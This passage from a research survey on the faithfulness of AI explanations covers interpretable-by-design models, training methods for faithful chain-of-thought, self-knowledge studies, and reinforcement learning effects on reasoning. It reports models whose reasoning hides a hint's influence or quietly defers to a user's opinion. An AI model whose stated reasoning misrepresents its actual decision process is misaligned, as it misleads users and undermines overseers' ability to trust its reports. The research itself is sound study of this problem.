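| Weight randomisation | The model's learned weights | Whether the attribution map changes | Part of the map ought to stay the same | The map is random noise | Parameters |
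| Planted words | A document not cited for the claim | Whether the citation moves | The model used its first source but accepts the new one | The model recalls the answer and picks sources by meaning | Control of the documents |
| Altered source | A fact in the documents | Whether the answer follows | The model used the source but rejects an implausible change | The model first answered from memory but follows the altered text | Control of the documents |
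| Hint | The question | Whether the reasoning discloses the hint | The answer switched by chance | The reasoning mentions the hint but hides its influence | Prompt and full reasoning |
| Edited reasoning | The written steps | Whether the answer changes | The model repairs the damage | The model follows text it did not originally need | Ability to insert reasoning |
| Forgetting a step | The model's parameters | Whether the answer changes | The model has another route to the answer | Forgetting damages other knowledge | Parameters and further training |
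| Early probe | Nothing | Whether internal activity predicts the answer | The reasoning genuinely checks a first guess | The probe misses the relevant information | Internal activity |
| CC-SHAP | Words in the input | Whether the same words matter to answer and explanation | The explanation needs words that the decision does not | The same words matter for different reasons | Token probabilities |
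| Human or model judge | Nothing | Signs of rationalisation in the text | Honest reasoning is untidy | The rationalisation is fluent | The text |
| Simulatability | Whether an observer sees the explanation | How well the observer predicts outputs | The true reason does not help with the chosen cases | The explanation gives away answers or useful facts | Outputs for further cases |

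## Systems built or trained so that the explanation matches the decision

Since every test of faithfulness can go wrong, some researchers try to prevent a mismatch between explanation and decision instead of detecting it. They either build systems that have to produce their output from the explanation, or train models to describe their own behaviour accurately.

### Deciding from selected evidence

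Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2023), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, built a search system called Select-and-Rank. A component called the selector reads the query and the whole document, then gives each sentence a weight w. A standard formula turns the weights into probabilities:

p(sentence i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ)

The selector uses these probabilities to choose a fixed number of sentences, such as 20. A second component, the ranker, scores the document using only those sentences. They also serve as the explanation, so a reader sees everything the ranker used from the document.

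Nobody labels the right sentences in advance. In the main version, the selector and the ranker learn together from labels that mark only whether each document is relevant. Because a sentence is either selected or left out, training cannot adjust the choice gradually, so the system trains with a smooth approximation that can partly include a sentence. Leonhardt and colleagues also tried training the selector and the ranker separately.

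In tests on three document collections, rankers that used 20 selected sentences did about as well as systems that used the whole document, and sometimes better. The selector probably helps by removing irrelevant text, so the design seems to reduce search quality little, if at all. However, the selected sentences explain only one document's score, so someone who wants to know why that document outranked another still has to compare the two.

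### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of one must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

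Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of data with meaningful columns. Rudin's example is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

The usual defence of post-hoc methods, which Lipton made in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) before Rudin's paper appeared, is that they let people examine an opaque model without giving up its performance. This matters most for images and text, where no one has a three-rule model that could replace the opaque one. Rudin's first argument also applies better to explanations of a whole model than to explanations of single decisions. The explanation "debt is above half of income" can be exactly right about one rejection by classifier A without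 reproducing the rest of the classifier's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a model's reputation for being interpretable, which attention weights also once had, is only a claim until someone tests it.

### A language model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tests whether Rudin's approach can work for text generation. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before the output. Guide Labs assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model learned to predict both the text and these labels.

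A language model normally finishes its computation by turning its internal activity into a score for each possible next token. In Steerling-8B that activity is a sum of parts, so the score is also a sum:

score of a token = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything unnamed

Suppose the concept "debt" contributes 2.0 to the score for "reject" and everything else contributes 0.5. Removing the debt concept from this sum lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. The model computes the score by adding the contributions that make up the explanation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. The unnamed part is necessary because no list of concepts covers everything in a text, but a large unnamed contribution would leave much of the output unexplained.

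The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding concepts imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as the models grew, and larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability.

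### Why was this evidence selected?

In both designs, the final step depends on the explanation, but an ordinary opaque network still chooses the sentences or activates the concepts. Suppose a lender builds a system that selects one fact from each application and decides from that fact alone:

| Application | Postcode | Selected fact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40,000, debts 30,000 | listed | "Debt is 75% of income" | reject |
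| Income 40,000, debts 30,000 | not listed | "Income is 40,000" | accept |

The part of the system that makes the decision does not receive the postcode. It rejects the first applicant because of the debt figure, which matches the explanation. But the selector chose that figure because of the postcode, and the same applicant with the same debts would get the loan at a different address.

A selection can also work as a code for the answer. A selector could learn to recognise relevant documents itself, then pick the title of every relevant page and the copyright notice of every irrelevant one. A ranker trained alongside it could learn that titles mean "relevant" and copyright notices mean "irrelevant". The ranking would be accurate and would depend entirely on the selected text, but the text would give no reason for it. This is the same weakness as label leakage in Camburu and colleagues' explain-first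 system, and training on relevance labels alone does not rule it out. Training the two components separately makes such a code less likely, because the ranker cannot learn which text the selector picks for each kind of document.

Checking for either problem requires changing something outside the selected evidence, such as the postcode, and seeing whether the selection changes.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

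*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the hint experiment into a training method. A model answers a question that contains a hint, then answers it again without the hint. A second model, the simulator, reads the first response and predicts the model's answer without the hint. The reasoning in the first response scores 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

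When the reasoning scores 0, the model rewrites it to say whether the hint mattered. It has up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Training does not penalise the model for following a hint, as long as its reasoning says that it did.

Most of the experiments used 1,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. Hase and Potts measured success with the G-mean:

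G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

The G-mean prevents a simulator from scoring well by always making the same prediction. If hints change 35% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no influence" is right 65% of the time, but its G-mean is zero.

Training GPT-OSS-120B raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Training also worked better than instructions. The trained Qwen3-235B scored 25 points higher than the untrained version, even when the untrained version's prompt described the test. Training usually lowered answer accuracy by only one or two points.

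The method had two clear failures:

- **Hints against an answer.** For hints such as a note marking an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. For hints in favour of an answer it rose from 34% to 72%.
- **Ordinary related questions.** When the altered question was a natural variant, such as one asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on hints also did not carry over to these questions.

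In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggests that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, then defended that view on moral grounds without stating that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but would adjust its response to the user's view. The later explanation is much more useful to a reader, but it may not describe how the untrained model reached the same answer. Training changed the model, and the new reasoning comes before the answer, so the model may now defer to the user through a different process.

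Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place this kind of training in a wider family that rewards self-consistency. A description scores 0 if it fits the model's behaviour on related inputs and −1 if it doesn't. Training can remove a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour. If a lender's letters give debt as the reason for a decision but its classifier uses postcodes, the lender could correct the letters or change the classifier to use debt instead. Either change would make the explanation faithful, but the consequences for applicants would be very different.

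Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also become consistent in useless ways. For instance, a model that gives the same cautious reply to everything is easy to describe. They suggest also rewarding helpfulness, and accept that consistency may reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility.

### Does a model know its own rules better than an outsider?

The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model can explain itself better than an outsider can, because it can draw on its own parameters. To test this, researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a second model, on the same examples, to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts better, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

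*Looking Inward* (Felix Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced this comparison. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 predicted properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts more accurately than other models trained on the same behaviour could predict them. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. A later study by Karvonen and colleagues also reported no advantage on questions about the effect of hints.

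In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. When asked, the models could report these weights fairly accurately. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, including about choices for which the researchers had not set the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of what people want in a flat. This avoids the problem in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, where a general theory could produce the same report as self-knowledge. But researchers can check the reports only if they already know the weights or can measure them.

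Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to predict the results of experiments on their internal activity. In one task, the model had to say how replacing part of that activity would change its output. In another, it had to say how removing a hint would change its answer. The table gives the share of completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

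| Change | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Remove a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The untrained results are very low, so without training the model does not report its self-knowledge, if it has any, in this form. The comparison with Llama supports privileged access, but Qwen could succeed at the hint task in a simpler way. A copy of Qwen can answer the question again while ignoring the hint, and will tend to make the same mistakes as the original, whereas Llama has different knowledge and makes different mistakes. Qwen could therefore predict its answer well without any record of how it reached the first one.

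In a third task, models had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,550 features that they had not seen in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did as well, with 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another well when their internal activity is similar.

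*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's ordinary explanation of its own answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model explaining its own answer had access to, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not produce separate reasoning.

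Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on behaviour from realistic conversations. They used an automated investigator to look for odd responses and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

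They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Predictions improved substantially, even on hints, which the training had not covered. But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model given the same conversation. In a direct test, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on examples of their own behaviour and on examples of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

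Teaching models to write free-form explanations was less successful. These helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific and false claims about what would have changed the behaviour.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports another negative result. Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted another model's.

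The evidence for privileged access is therefore mixed, and resemblance between models could explain some of the positive results. An explanation can be accurate without privileged access, but if an outsider can predict the model just as well, there is less reason to trust the model's own account over the outsider's.

### When training rewards only the answer

Chen, Benton and colleagues found that rewarding only correct final answers during training improved models' disclosure of hints, but only up to a point. This kind of training did not clearly improve the citations of search agents.

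In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks. They cut its reasoning short at many points and measured how much each cut changed the probability of its final answer. They also checked whether another model, given only the reasoning, reached the same answer as when it was also given the question.

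The answers' dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about rearranging grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The model may have learned to do some tasks without writing out its reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, a version trained to answer immediately was about 5 points more accurate than the version trained to reason. On the other tasks, the version trained to reason was 18 points more accurate.

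Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, started models off with a flawed argument and watched how they continued. They counted a model as faithful if the argument influenced its reasoning or answer, and if it explained any change of position along the way. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on example responses lowered the faithful share:

| Model family | Trained on examples | With reinforcement learning added |
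|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 60.05% | 46.32% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 61.38% | 50.93% |

A model that corrects the planted error without saying so fails this test, so part of the decline could come from better error correction. Reinforcement learning without the earlier examples left MiMo-7B at 58.74%, close to the base model's 59.33%, so the decline is not inevitable. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found a similar decline in models that answer questions about images. As training went on, the share of responses with correct reasoning that matched the answer often fell.

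In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models and reached the opposite conclusion. When they removed one sentence of reasoning at a time on mathematics problems, the answer changed 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

Basu and Chakraborty's evidence for that cause is weak. The two DeepSeek models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, are distilled, meaning they were trained by imitation. Grok-4's developer had not disclosed its training method, so Basu and Chakraborty classed it as lacking the training in question partly because of how it behaved in their test. The o4-mini results also look odd. When given one sentence of its reasoning about whether a review was positive or negative, the model recovered its original answer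 only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between two options should succeed about half the time, so the model may often have given no usable answer. Yu and colleagues and Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model, which better isolates the effect of training.

Other forms of training can reverse the decline, at least by the researchers' own measures. For eight tasks with poor reasoning, Yu and colleagues showed the model 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning. Its dependence score ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy also improved. Rewarding dependence or sufficiency directly also raised both measures without lowering accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewarded search agents for basing their reasoning on the documents they had found, which improved faithfulness and accuracy. However, the link between reasoning and answer did not improve consistently on simpler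 questions.

A reward based on a faithfulness test can also fail to improve faithfulness. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the reward measured how much a model's decisions depended on its written reasoning, but training did not increase even that dependence. The measure mostly responded to whether any reasoning was present, so a model could earn the reward if its decisions depended on having some text there, regardless of the content. Changing the random seed affected the results more than changing the reward did, so researchers who compare one training run per method could easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.
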